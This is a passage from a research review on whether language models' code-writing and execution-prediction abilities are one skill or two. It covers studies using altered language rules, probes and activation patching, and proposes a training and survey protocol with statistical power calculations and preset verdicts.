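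Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, ran this experiment on models that are now outdated. Their prompts described an invented language, ThonPy, which is identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. For example, "qrstu"[4] is "u" in Python but "t" in ThonPy. The researchers used simple questions like this to check that the models could follow the rule.

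For prediction, the team used 113 tests of HumanEval programs whose outputs differ between the two languages. They removed the descriptions and gave each function an uninformative name. For code writing, they used the 53 HumanEval problems whose standard solution fails in ThonPy. The table gives scores without written reasoning because the team tested code writing only under that condition.

| Model | Predicting, Python | Predicting, ThonPy | Writing, Python | Writing, ThonPy | Simple questions, ThonPy |
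|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.4% | 18.6% | 82.5% | 40.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.8% | 9.7% | 68.9% | 25.1% | 21.3% |
| Claude 1.3 | 35.4% | 13.3% | 47.6% | 15.7% | 31.1% |

GPT-4's writing score fell by about half and its prediction score by about two-thirds, while both of Claude's scores fell by about two-thirds. The test had so few items that the difference between GPT-4's two drops could be due to chance.

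Writing may also hold up better than prediction even if the two are the same skill, because a model can avoid the new rule in programs it writes, but not when it has to predict the output of a program that uses it. For example, a program that goes through a list item by item, without using position numbers, works equally well in both languages. A fairer test would use only problems that can't be solved without the changed operation, or would reject programs that don't use it.

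GPT-3.5 and Claude got most of the simple questions wrong, so their other ThonPy scores are weak evidence of whether the skills are separate. GPT-4 got 78.1% of them right, but at that rate it would look up four items in a row correctly only 37% of the time. It may therefore have scored low on prediction because it applied one new rule unreliably rather than because it couldn't follow programs. Letting GPT-4 reason in writing raised its score on the simple questions to 90.9%, but its prediction score only to 24.8%.

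Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested code writing with a change that real Python allows. `len, print = print, len` swaps the names of two built-in functions, so that `len` prints a value and `print` measures its length. To print the length of `x`, a program must then use `len(print(x))`. The familiar `print(len(x))` would print `x` itself and then crash.

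The team took 1,000 functions from public projects and put a statement like this before each one. They then compared the probabilities that models assigned to two versions of the function's code, one with the names exchanged to match the statement and one left unchanged. Every model tested this way gave a higher probability to the unchanged version, which was wrong, every time. In two families of models, OPT and GPT-3, this preference was stronger in larger models. The team also asked chat models to choose between the two versions. Anthropic's models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, did so less than 4% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%.

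The probability test measures how probable a piece of text is under a model, which is not the same as what the model would write if it worked through the problem. The results for chat models are stronger evidence, but choosing between two finished programs is also a different task from writing one. The study does show that the models of 2023 had a strong bias toward familiar code.

### Newer models under altered rules

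Later work suggests that the best models can overcome such habits, at least when they predict what short programs do. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, introduced a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench. It uses a small C-like language and gives the model formal rules for what every kind of statement does. In one altered version, familiar operators exchange meanings. For example, plus subtracts and "<" means "greater than". In another, symbols from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords, so models can learn what the symbols mean only from the rules.

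In one task, a model predicts the final value of every variable in a program. The table gives results for 162 short programs adapted by hand from common benchmarks. Llama was prompted to reason step by step, and the other models do so by default.

| Model | No rules given | Standard rules | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
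| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The last two columns distinguish being unable to work from a list of rules from being unable to override a habit. QwQ-32B scored 86% with symbols it had to look up but 7% with familiar symbols that had new meanings, so it could follow the rules when it had no habit to override. The title's claim that models lean on what they learned in training fits QwQ-32B and Llama well, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost almost nothing under either change.

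Scores depend heavily on how the rules are written. The figures above come from a notation that breaks each calculation into very small steps. When the rules were rewritten in a second notation that describes the same language in larger steps, QwQ-32B's score with exchanged meanings rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. The programs were equally hard to follow in both tests, so a low score with one notation doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. A tester who compares writing with prediction should give the model exactly the same rules for both tasks and try more than one way of stating them.

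Even the best models had trouble with longer programs. A program generator produced 165 programs with a median length of 794 lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% on these under standard rules and 39% when the operators' meanings were exchanged, while GPT-5 mini scored 55% and 17%. Long programs give a model more chances to revert to reading a plus sign as addition.

A follow-up study, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), requires less tracing. A model only has to say whether a program runs without error and, if not, which rule it breaks. The team took 491 working programs and made five faulty copies of each, every copy with one fault, such as a division by zero or a "break" outside any loop. They tested only open models of up to 32 billion parameters.

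The best of these models scored 97% to 99% on short programs under standard rules and about 20 points less with exchanged meanings. That loss is not much larger than the share of programs that divide by zero (one in six). Division by zero is also the only one of the five faults whose symbol changes meaning in this version of the language, so the models may have missed this fault and handled most of the rest as before. For the same reason, exchanged meanings were a milder test here than in the earlier study, and most models lost more points when the symbols were new.

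Neither of these studies includes a writing task, so they don't show whether a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro could write programs under the exchanged rules as well as it predicts what they do. Most of what a test would need already exists, since Thimmaiah and colleagues' software for running programs in the altered languages could also run programs that models write.

A test can also keep a program's meaning but put it in a form that models seldom see. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?*, converted 164 HumanEval solutions from C++ into the low-level code that a compiler uses internally, then asked models to turn it back into C++. From the least optimized version of this code, GPT-4 produced 161 programs, of which 34 ran and 15 passed all their tests. Models sometimes left out conditions inside loops and guessed what the loop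 did. But this task requires reading one program and writing another, so a failure doesn't show whether the model misread the first or miswrote the second.

### Reading a model's internal state

Correct answers under altered rules show that a model is using the rules, but not whether it uses the same internal parts to write code and to predict what the code does. To test that, researchers have to examine the model's internal states.

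A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises that list at every layer. *PatchLens* (2026), which shows non-experts ways to study these numbers, divides the methods into those that read the numbers to show what a model represents and those that change them to show what it uses.

Researchers usually read a model's internal numbers with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a fact from them. For the running-total function, they could record these numbers at line 5 for thousands of inputs and train a probe to recover the value of total. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the numbers contain that value in some form.

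In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) used probes on a model while it wrote programs. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 random programs for a robot that moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. The programs had 6 to 10 instructions and no loops or branches. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the grids the program turned them into, but never the grids in between. By the end of training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

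As the model wrote each instruction, probes were used to predict from its internal states where the robot would be at that point, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. Average accuracy was 63.2% for the simplest probe and 82.3% for the most complex. In the second half of training, probe accuracy and the model's success at writing programs rose together, with an R² between 0.82 and 0.90. This suggests that the model tracked the robot's state while writing, although almost anything that improves steadily during training would show a similar correlation.

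A capable probe could also succeed by learning to execute the instructions itself, even if the model's internal numbers held only the starting grid and a list of the instructions so far. Jin and Rinard tested this by giving the instructions different meanings, for example by making "turn right" move the robot forward. They worked out where the robot would be under the new meanings, then trained new probes to read those positions from the same internal numbers. If the numbers held only this information, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

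| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right exchanged | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest (linear) | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All three probes did best with the real meanings, which supports Jin and Rinard's conclusion that the model represents some of what its programs do. But the most complex probe still scored 76.1% with meanings the model had never encountered, so most of its 82.3% with the real meanings isn't evidence of what the model represents. The 12-point difference for the middle probe is more convincing.

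Jin and Rinard's experiment shows that writing code can involve a form of state prediction, but the result may not carry over to ordinary program synthesis. Their model had to find a route from one grid to another, and knowing the robot's position helps at every step. A model writing a familiar function from an English description may have less need to track values.

### Changing a model's internal state

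A probe may read information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Jin and Rinard call their experiment an intervention, but they changed the meanings that the probes had to learn and left the model unchanged, so they couldn't test whether the model used what it represented.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) makes the same distinction between information that is present and information that a model uses, and tests for use with a method called activation patching. Consider a program of three lines:

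```
a = 8
b = a
c = b
```

A researcher asks the model for c and records its internal numbers. The researcher then changes the first line to "a = 3" and asks again, but this time replaces some of the model's numbers with those from the first run. If the answer moves from 3 back toward 8, the replaced numbers carried information that the model used. To measure this, let d be the model's score for the answer 8 minus its score for the answer 3. The effect of the patch is

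(d_patched − d_changed) / (d_original − d_changed),

where the labels refer to the patched run, the unpatched run with a = 3, and the original run with a = 8. The result is 1 if the patch fully restores the original preference and 0 if it has no effect. By repeating this at different layers and positions, researchers can find where the information travels. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* applies the method to long series of rearrangements, much like the shuffles that Code World Model had to follow.

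*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) applies patching to chains of assignments like the one above. Replacing the model's internal numbers strongly affected the answer at the right-hand sides of the assignments that lead to it, and at the final question. The value therefore moved along the chain that a person would follow. The analysis concentrates on programs where the shortcut of guessing a value from the first few lines gives the wrong answer. In those programs, one or two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) accounted for much of the effect at the first link of the chain. These results are much stronger evidence that a model follows a program than a correct answer alone.

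Patching also has limits. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which uses patching to study how models handle code with conflicting clues to its meaning, repeats a warning from Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda. A patch shows that part of a model contributes to a result in one setup, but it doesn't explain the whole procedure the model follows. For example, a part that matters for three assignments in a row may not matter for a loop.

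None of these studies compares the mechanisms that one model uses for the two tasks. Jin and Rinard examined a model that writes programs, while the work on variable binding examined one that predicts values, and the two models used different languages. A direct comparison would take one model that can do both tasks. Patching would identify the parts that carry the value of `total` when the model predicts what the function returns, and those parts would then be disabled while the model writes the same function.

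Predicting what code does and writing it both require a model to recognize Python's keywords, match names and handle numbers, so disabling parts that do any of these would harm both tasks even if the rest of the machinery were separate. The experiment would therefore need a third task that uses the same code without running or writing it, such as counting how often a variable appears. If disabling the parts harmed prediction and writing but not counting, those parts would be more likely to have something to do with what the program does.

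## Designing a test that could settle the question

Settling whether writing code and predicting what it does are one skill or two requires both a survey of existing models and a training experiment. The survey can show how strongly the two abilities correlate across models, and the experiment can show whether one improves without the other. The protocol below uses the same problems for both, and a small laboratory that can fine-tune a model of 3 to 8 billion parameters could carry it out.

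### Writing the problems

The laboratory writes 400 new problems, a number calculated below. Each problem has a description, a correct program, a subtly wrong program and three inputs. For the running-total function f, the wrong program could reset the total when it reaches 10 instead of when it exceeds 10.

Models are unlikely to have seen new problems in training, but the solutions may consist of familiar parts. The wrong program shows whether a model relies on those parts, provided that the correct and wrong programs return different outputs for every input. A model that gives the correct program's output for the wrong one has probably relied on what the code is meant to do. The laboratory should count such answers separately from other errors, as Yang and colleagues did.

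The three inputs produce runs of about 20, 200 and 2,000 executed lines. They all go to the same program, so a drop in accuracy on longer runs can't come from a change of program. Longer runs should take the same branches in roughly the same proportions, and the answer should stay equally short, for example by having f return only the final total.

Before testing any model, the laboratory runs every program several times and drops those whose outputs vary. It also checks that each question about a variable's value refers to the intended point in the run. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* had to collect 69 predictions again after an audit found errors in the checkpoints of seven programs.

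### Five tasks on every problem

| Task | What the model sees | Right answer | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the program | Description | A program that passes every test | 2 |
| Write a missing line | Description, and the correct program without one line | A line that makes the program pass every test | 2 |
| Predict the output from code | One of the two programs and an input | What that program returns | 12 |
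| Predict the output from the description | Description and an input | What the correct program returns | 3 |
| Predict a state | The correct program, an input and a point in the run | The value of one variable | 6 |

The counts include repeats in an altered language, which the next part explains. The missing-line task adds the second measure of writing needed to test the two-factor claim. Its answers are about as short as predicted outputs. Questions about the program's state during a run identify models that predict the right output without tracing its steps.

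Asking a model to predict an output from a description and an input, without any code, tests its understanding of the request separately from its ability to read code. *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines this task and contrasts it with CRUXEval, which provides the program and no description. It tested GPT-4-Turbo on 442 LiveCodeBench problems, using the most common of several answers for each method. The model was right 74.2% of the time when it answered directly from the description, 72.2% when it wrote a program and then traced it, and 75.5% when a computer ran the program instead. A model can therefore often predict an output without seeing any code, so the laboratory should leave the description out when it tests prediction from code.

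The task also helps explain failures at writing. Han and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write out a method in ordinary language and work through it on the input. On problems where the model's programs were wrong, the ordinary-language method gave the right output 53.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for running the programs. A model can therefore understand a request well enough to work out the answer and still write a faulty program. If it fails at both, it may have misunderstood the request.

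The DUET experiments also show why the laboratory should define difficulty in advance. Han and colleagues rated an input as hard if few of ten programs written by GPT-4-Turbo gave the right output for it. On the hard inputs, Llama 3.1 8B did better by working through a method in words (41.2%) than by writing a program and having a computer run it (23.7%). When they used the contest's own ratings instead, writing and running a program did better on the hard problems (43.9% against 27.3%). A rating based on model-written programs would also make difficulty at prediction depend partly on skill at writing, a problem that run length avoids.

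### Thinking and altered rules

Every model does every task with thinking on and with it off, because thinking can change prediction scores by tens of points. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) is a useful precedent for the details. It tests each model on every question under each of three limits on written reasoning, with a separate, fixed allowance for the final answer so that a model that uses up its reasoning limit still has room to answer. It also randomizes the order of the runs and freezes the plan before collecting data.

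The laboratory repeats all the tasks that involve code, this time using the altered Python in which plus and minus swap meanings. It rewrites each program so that only the symbols change and the steps, values and output stay the same. The programs should use plus and minus only on numbers, and every problem should need at least one of the two.

Each model answers each of the 25 questions four times with thinking on and four times with it off. That makes 200 answers per problem and 80,000 per model, most of them only a few words long. The laboratory should keep each model's usual amount of randomness. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing it to get steadier scores, because doing so can change what the model does and can even increase the remaining noise.

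A correct answer should count even if its format is wrong. In the October 2026 benchmark, 11% of responses broke the required format, and 276 of those 1,231 responses were still correct. The share that broke the format ranged from 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol with high thinking to 27% for Qwen3.8-27B with high thinking, so rejecting every misformatted answer would have penalized some models much more than others.

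### Training four copies

The training experiment starts from one base model that scores neither near zero nor near the maximum on either skill. The laboratory trains four copies of it: one with extra synthesis data, one with extra traces, one with both, and one with neither.

| Copy | First half of the training text | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | General text | Programs, and general text to fill the space |
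| Synthesis only | Descriptions with solutions | Programs, and general text to fill the space |
| Traces only | General text | The same programs with traces |
| Both | Descriptions with solutions | The same programs with traces |

All four copies train on the same number of tokens. They also see the same programs in the second half, so a benefit from traces can't come from reading more code. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* includes a similar control, a model trained on the same 3,208 C files without the traces. That control equalizes the programs but not the amount of text, because traces are long. Here general text makes up the difference, so the copy that gets both kinds of data has as much practice at writing code as the copy that gets only synthesis data. To keep traces manageable, the laboratory can drop any with more than 10,000 recorded events, as Meta's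 team did for *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*.

Meta's experiment with Code World Model did not include the copy trained on traces alone. With all four copies, the laboratory can measure the effect of traces twice, once without the synthesis data and once with it. The average of the two effects is the main effect of traces. The difference between them, called the interaction, shows whether traces help more when a model is also trained to write code.

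Experiments of this form are feasible with small models. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five changes to a small language model's training recipe in various combinations. The benefits mostly added up. The team repeated the training from a second random starting point, and the three largest interactions between changes kept their direction.

Such repeats are necessary because two runs with identical data end in slightly different models. Testing on more problems doesn't remove this noise, because a lucky training run can raise a model's scores on many problems at once. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026), the MBPP scores of Qwen3-8B had a standard deviation of 0.8 points over three runs with one kind of training data. Scores could vary more with longer training on different data. Three runs of each copy, or twelve in all, is a sensible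 minimum. If the standard deviation between runs is s and there are R runs of each copy, this noise adds a standard error of s/√R to a main effect and 2s/√R to an interaction. With three runs of each copy and an s of 0.8, these standard errors are 0.46 and 0.92 points.

The tests must use question formats that the training data did not contain, because otherwise a higher score may only show that the model has learned the format. If the training traces list variables line by line, for example, one test could ask in a full sentence what the function returns, and another could ask for the value of the variable `total` after the loop's fifth pass.

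The analysis should allow for losses as well as gains. Rahmani cites earlier experiments in which training on traces made models worse, or taught them to write accurate traces without much improving their code writing. The copies should also predict outputs from descriptions. Jiang and colleagues found that training only on writing code hardly improved that skill, while adding execution exercises improved it steadily. These exercises may therefore teach a model to calculate more carefully in general, and a gain on this task would show that.

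### Turning scores into abilities

For the survey, about 60 models from at least ten developers do the same tasks. Raw percentages are a poor basis for comparing them, because a gain from 50% to 60% may not mean the same as one from 89% to 99%. Item response theory, which educational testers use to score exams, instead estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. The chance of success is

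P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability at that kind of task, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates able models from less able ones. If θ equals b, the chance is 50%. If a is 1 and θ is one unit above b, it is 73%, and if θ is one unit below b, it is 27%.

The laboratory fits two versions of this statistical model to the survey data. The one-ability version gives each language model a single θ for writing and predicting. The two-ability version gives it one θ for the two writing tasks and another for predicting outputs and states from code, and estimates the correlation r between the two abilities. If writing and predicting are one ability, r should be 1. Because the formula allows for chance successes and failures, noise in the scores should not systematically lower r the way it lowers an ordinary correlation.

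The two-ability version will always fit the data at least as well, because it has more quantities to adjust. The fair comparison is how well each version predicts answers that were not used to fit it. The laboratory sets aside a fifth of the data, fits both versions to the rest, and calculates each version's log-loss on the answers set aside. Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the version gave to what happened. An outcome given a probability of 80% scores 0.22 and one given 20% scores 1.61, so lower is better. The laboratory must set aside all four of a model's answers to a question together, because three of them would reveal the fourth.

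*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison using the results of 81 models on 398 questions from a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Log-loss was 0.470 with one ability and 0.258 with three, one for each type of request. A one-ability version that also gave each question a minimum chance of success, whatever the model's ability, reached 0.322, so about 70% of the improvement required no extra abilities. The two versions in the laboratory's comparison must therefore use the same formula for the chance of success, or the effect of a better formula could be mistaken for a second skill.

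The laboratory should decide beforehand which tasks belong to which ability. Some methods instead sort tasks into groups based on the data, and researchers interpret the groups afterwards. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) argues that such groups are a product of the analysis, not a hypothesis that the data could disprove.

A second ability could also reflect careful calculation, or skill at giving exact values, instead of an understanding of code. To check this, the laboratory fits a third version of the model, with a separate ability for predicting outputs from descriptions. If that ability correlates almost perfectly with the ability to predict outputs from code, the laboratory has not found a separate skill at following programs.

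Sixty models is a small sample for this method. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that estimates of a question's difficulty from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human exams. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) adds that when a model's answers vary a lot between attempts, a small number of questions gives no reliable signal, and cites two studies in which item response theory worked poorly for language models. Collecting four answers per question helps. The laboratory can also assume that the difficulties within each task and run length follow a bell curve, which keeps individual estimates from becoming extreme. As a check, it should calculate an ordinary correlation between the scores, corrected for noise. If the two methods disagree, the survey has not settled the question.

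### How many problems

Suppose the laboratory wants to detect whether traces raise a model's writing score from 15% to 19%. The number of problems it needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²,

where d is the difference to detect, here 0.04, and V is the variance of the difference between two copies' results on a problem. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

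If each copy answers different problems, V is 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.19 × 0.81, or 0.281, and n is about 1,380 for each copy. If both copies answer the same problems, a hard problem tends to lower both scores, so it affects the difference less. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for this case:

V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

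where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and ρ is the correlation between the two copies' results on the same problem. With a ρ of 0.5, V falls to 0.141 and n to about 690. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing typically reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15.

Kotawala warns that multiplying the number of problems from a calculator for unpaired tests by 1 − ρ gives about half the number needed if the calculator's formula includes the variance of only one of the two scores. In this example, that would mean 345 problems instead of 690.

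Collecting several answers per problem further reduces the number of problems needed. V comes partly from differences between problems and partly from randomness in the answers, and Miller shows that collecting K answers per problem divides the random part by K. If randomness accounts for 0.100 of the 0.141, four answers per problem reduce V to 0.041 + 0.025, or 0.066, and n to about 330.

| Design | Problems needed |
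|---|---|
| Different problems for each copy, one answer each | 1,380 per copy |
| Same problems, one answer each | 690 |
| Same problems, four answers each | 330 |

The protocol uses 400 problems to leave some room for differences between training runs. Fewer could be enough, because copies of one base model tend to fail on the same problems. When Wang compared two models trained from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, the noise from the choice of problems was only about a sixth as large as the noise from randomness in the answers.

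A model that misreads a program may get every question about it wrong, so the standard error must be calculated with each problem, including all its inputs and versions, as one unit. For one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. A free Python library, *evalci* (2026), can do these calculations and correct for multiple comparisons.

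### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. The laboratory has trained each of the four copies three times and tested them in ordinary Python with thinking off. The three runs of the copy that got neither kind of extra data wrote 227, 240 and 253 correct programs in 1,600 attempts (400 problems with four answers each). These are 14.2%, 15.0% and 15.8%, with an average of 15.0%. The same calculation for the other copies and tasks gives this table:

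| Copy | Writing programs | Output from code | Output from description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Synthesis only | 24.8% | 40.8% | 33.0% |
| Traces only | 15.4% | 58.0% | 30.6% |
| Both | 25.4% | 59.2% | 33.8% |

Traces raised writing by 0.4 points without the synthesis data and by 0.6 points with it, so their main effect on writing is the average, 0.5 points. The other main effects are calculated the same way. Suppose the standard error, including noise from problems, answers and training runs, is 1.2 points for an effect on writing and 0.9 for an effect on predicting from code. Each 95% interval then extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated effect.

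| Effect | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis data on writing | 9.9 points | 7.5 to 12.3 |
| Traces on writing | 0.5 points | −1.9 to 2.9 |
| Traces on output from code | 18.2 points | 16.4 to 20.0 |
| Synthesis data on output from code | 1.0 point | −0.8 to 2.8 |

A very imprecise experiment would produce an interval that includes zero even if transfer had occurred, so the laboratory decided beforehand to call transfer small only if the whole interval lay below a third of the gain from direct training. For writing, that limit is 3.3 (a third of 9.9), and the interval for training on traces ends at 2.9. For prediction, the limit is 6.1 (a third of 18.2), and the interval for training on synthesis data ends at 2.8. Both transfer effects therefore count as small, which makes this a double dissociation in training.

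Training on traces improved prediction from descriptions by only 0.7 points, so more careful calculation and learning to give exact values can't explain most of the 18.2-point gain. The copies therefore learned something specific to following code.

Suppose the estimated correlation between the two abilities in the survey of 60 models is 0.94, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.00. Suppose also that the log-loss on hidden answers is 0.431 with one ability and 0.430 with two, and that the standard error of the difference is 0.002. Then including a second ability does not measurably improve predictions of the hidden answers.

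Writing code and predicting what it does can be trained separately, but existing models that are better at one are nearly always better at the other. These findings are compatible because developers may train their models on both skills.

### What existing studies have done

Researchers have tried most parts of this protocol separately. The October 2026 benchmark varies run length and thinking and includes questions about states, but it has no writing task. Yang and colleagues also tested only prediction, using subtly changed programs. Wu and colleagues tested both skills under an altered rule, and Gao and colleagues tested both on the same problems. LiveCodeBench includes writing and both kinds of output prediction, but not all three on every problem.

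In the training experiments, Meta's teams and Jiang and colleagues added execution data to a model's training and measured both skills. No published study appears to have trained four copies of one model on synthesis data, execution traces, both or neither, with equal training and several runs of each. Nor does any appear to have fitted one-ability and two-ability statistical models to results for writing code and predicting its execution on the same problems, or to have set all five tasks on one set of problems under ordinary and altered rules.

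### Verdicts to fix in advance

The laboratory should publish its rules for the verdict before it collects any data, because afterwards it could make almost any pattern of scores fit one of the four senses of "distinct". The limits of 0.7 and one third in the table are judgment calls, and another laboratory could reasonably choose others. A correlation of 0.7 between the two abilities means that one accounts for about half of the variation in the other. A result between the rows, such as an interval that includes 0.7, leaves the claim open.

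| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Among models of similar overall ability, the whole interval for r is below 0.7 | Supports weak correlation |
| Among such models, the whole interval for r is above 0.7 | Refutes weak correlation |
| Two abilities predict hidden answers better than one by more than two standard errors, and predicting from code also separates from predicting from descriptions | Supports two factors |
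| Two abilities do better, but predicting from code and from descriptions go together almost perfectly | Does not support two factors, since the second ability may be calculation or answer format |
| Two abilities do no better than one, and the interval for r lies entirely above 0.9 | Counts against two factors |
| Each kind of training improves its own skill, and its effect on the other is below a third of what direct training achieves | Supports separate training in both directions |
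| This holds for only one kind of training | Supports separate training in that direction, if the other skill had room to improve |
| Each kind of training improves both skills, and its effect on the other is above a third of what direct training achieves | Refutes separate training for these kinds of data |
| One kind of training fails to improve even its own skill | No verdict on whether that training transfers |
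| A gap between writing and predicting appears in ordinary Python but not under the altered rule, which the model can follow | Supports none of the four claims, since recall may explain the gap |
| Disabling the parts of a model that carry values during prediction harms prediction but not writing | Supports separate machinery |
| Disabling those parts harms both, but not a control task such as counting variable names | Counts against separate machinery |
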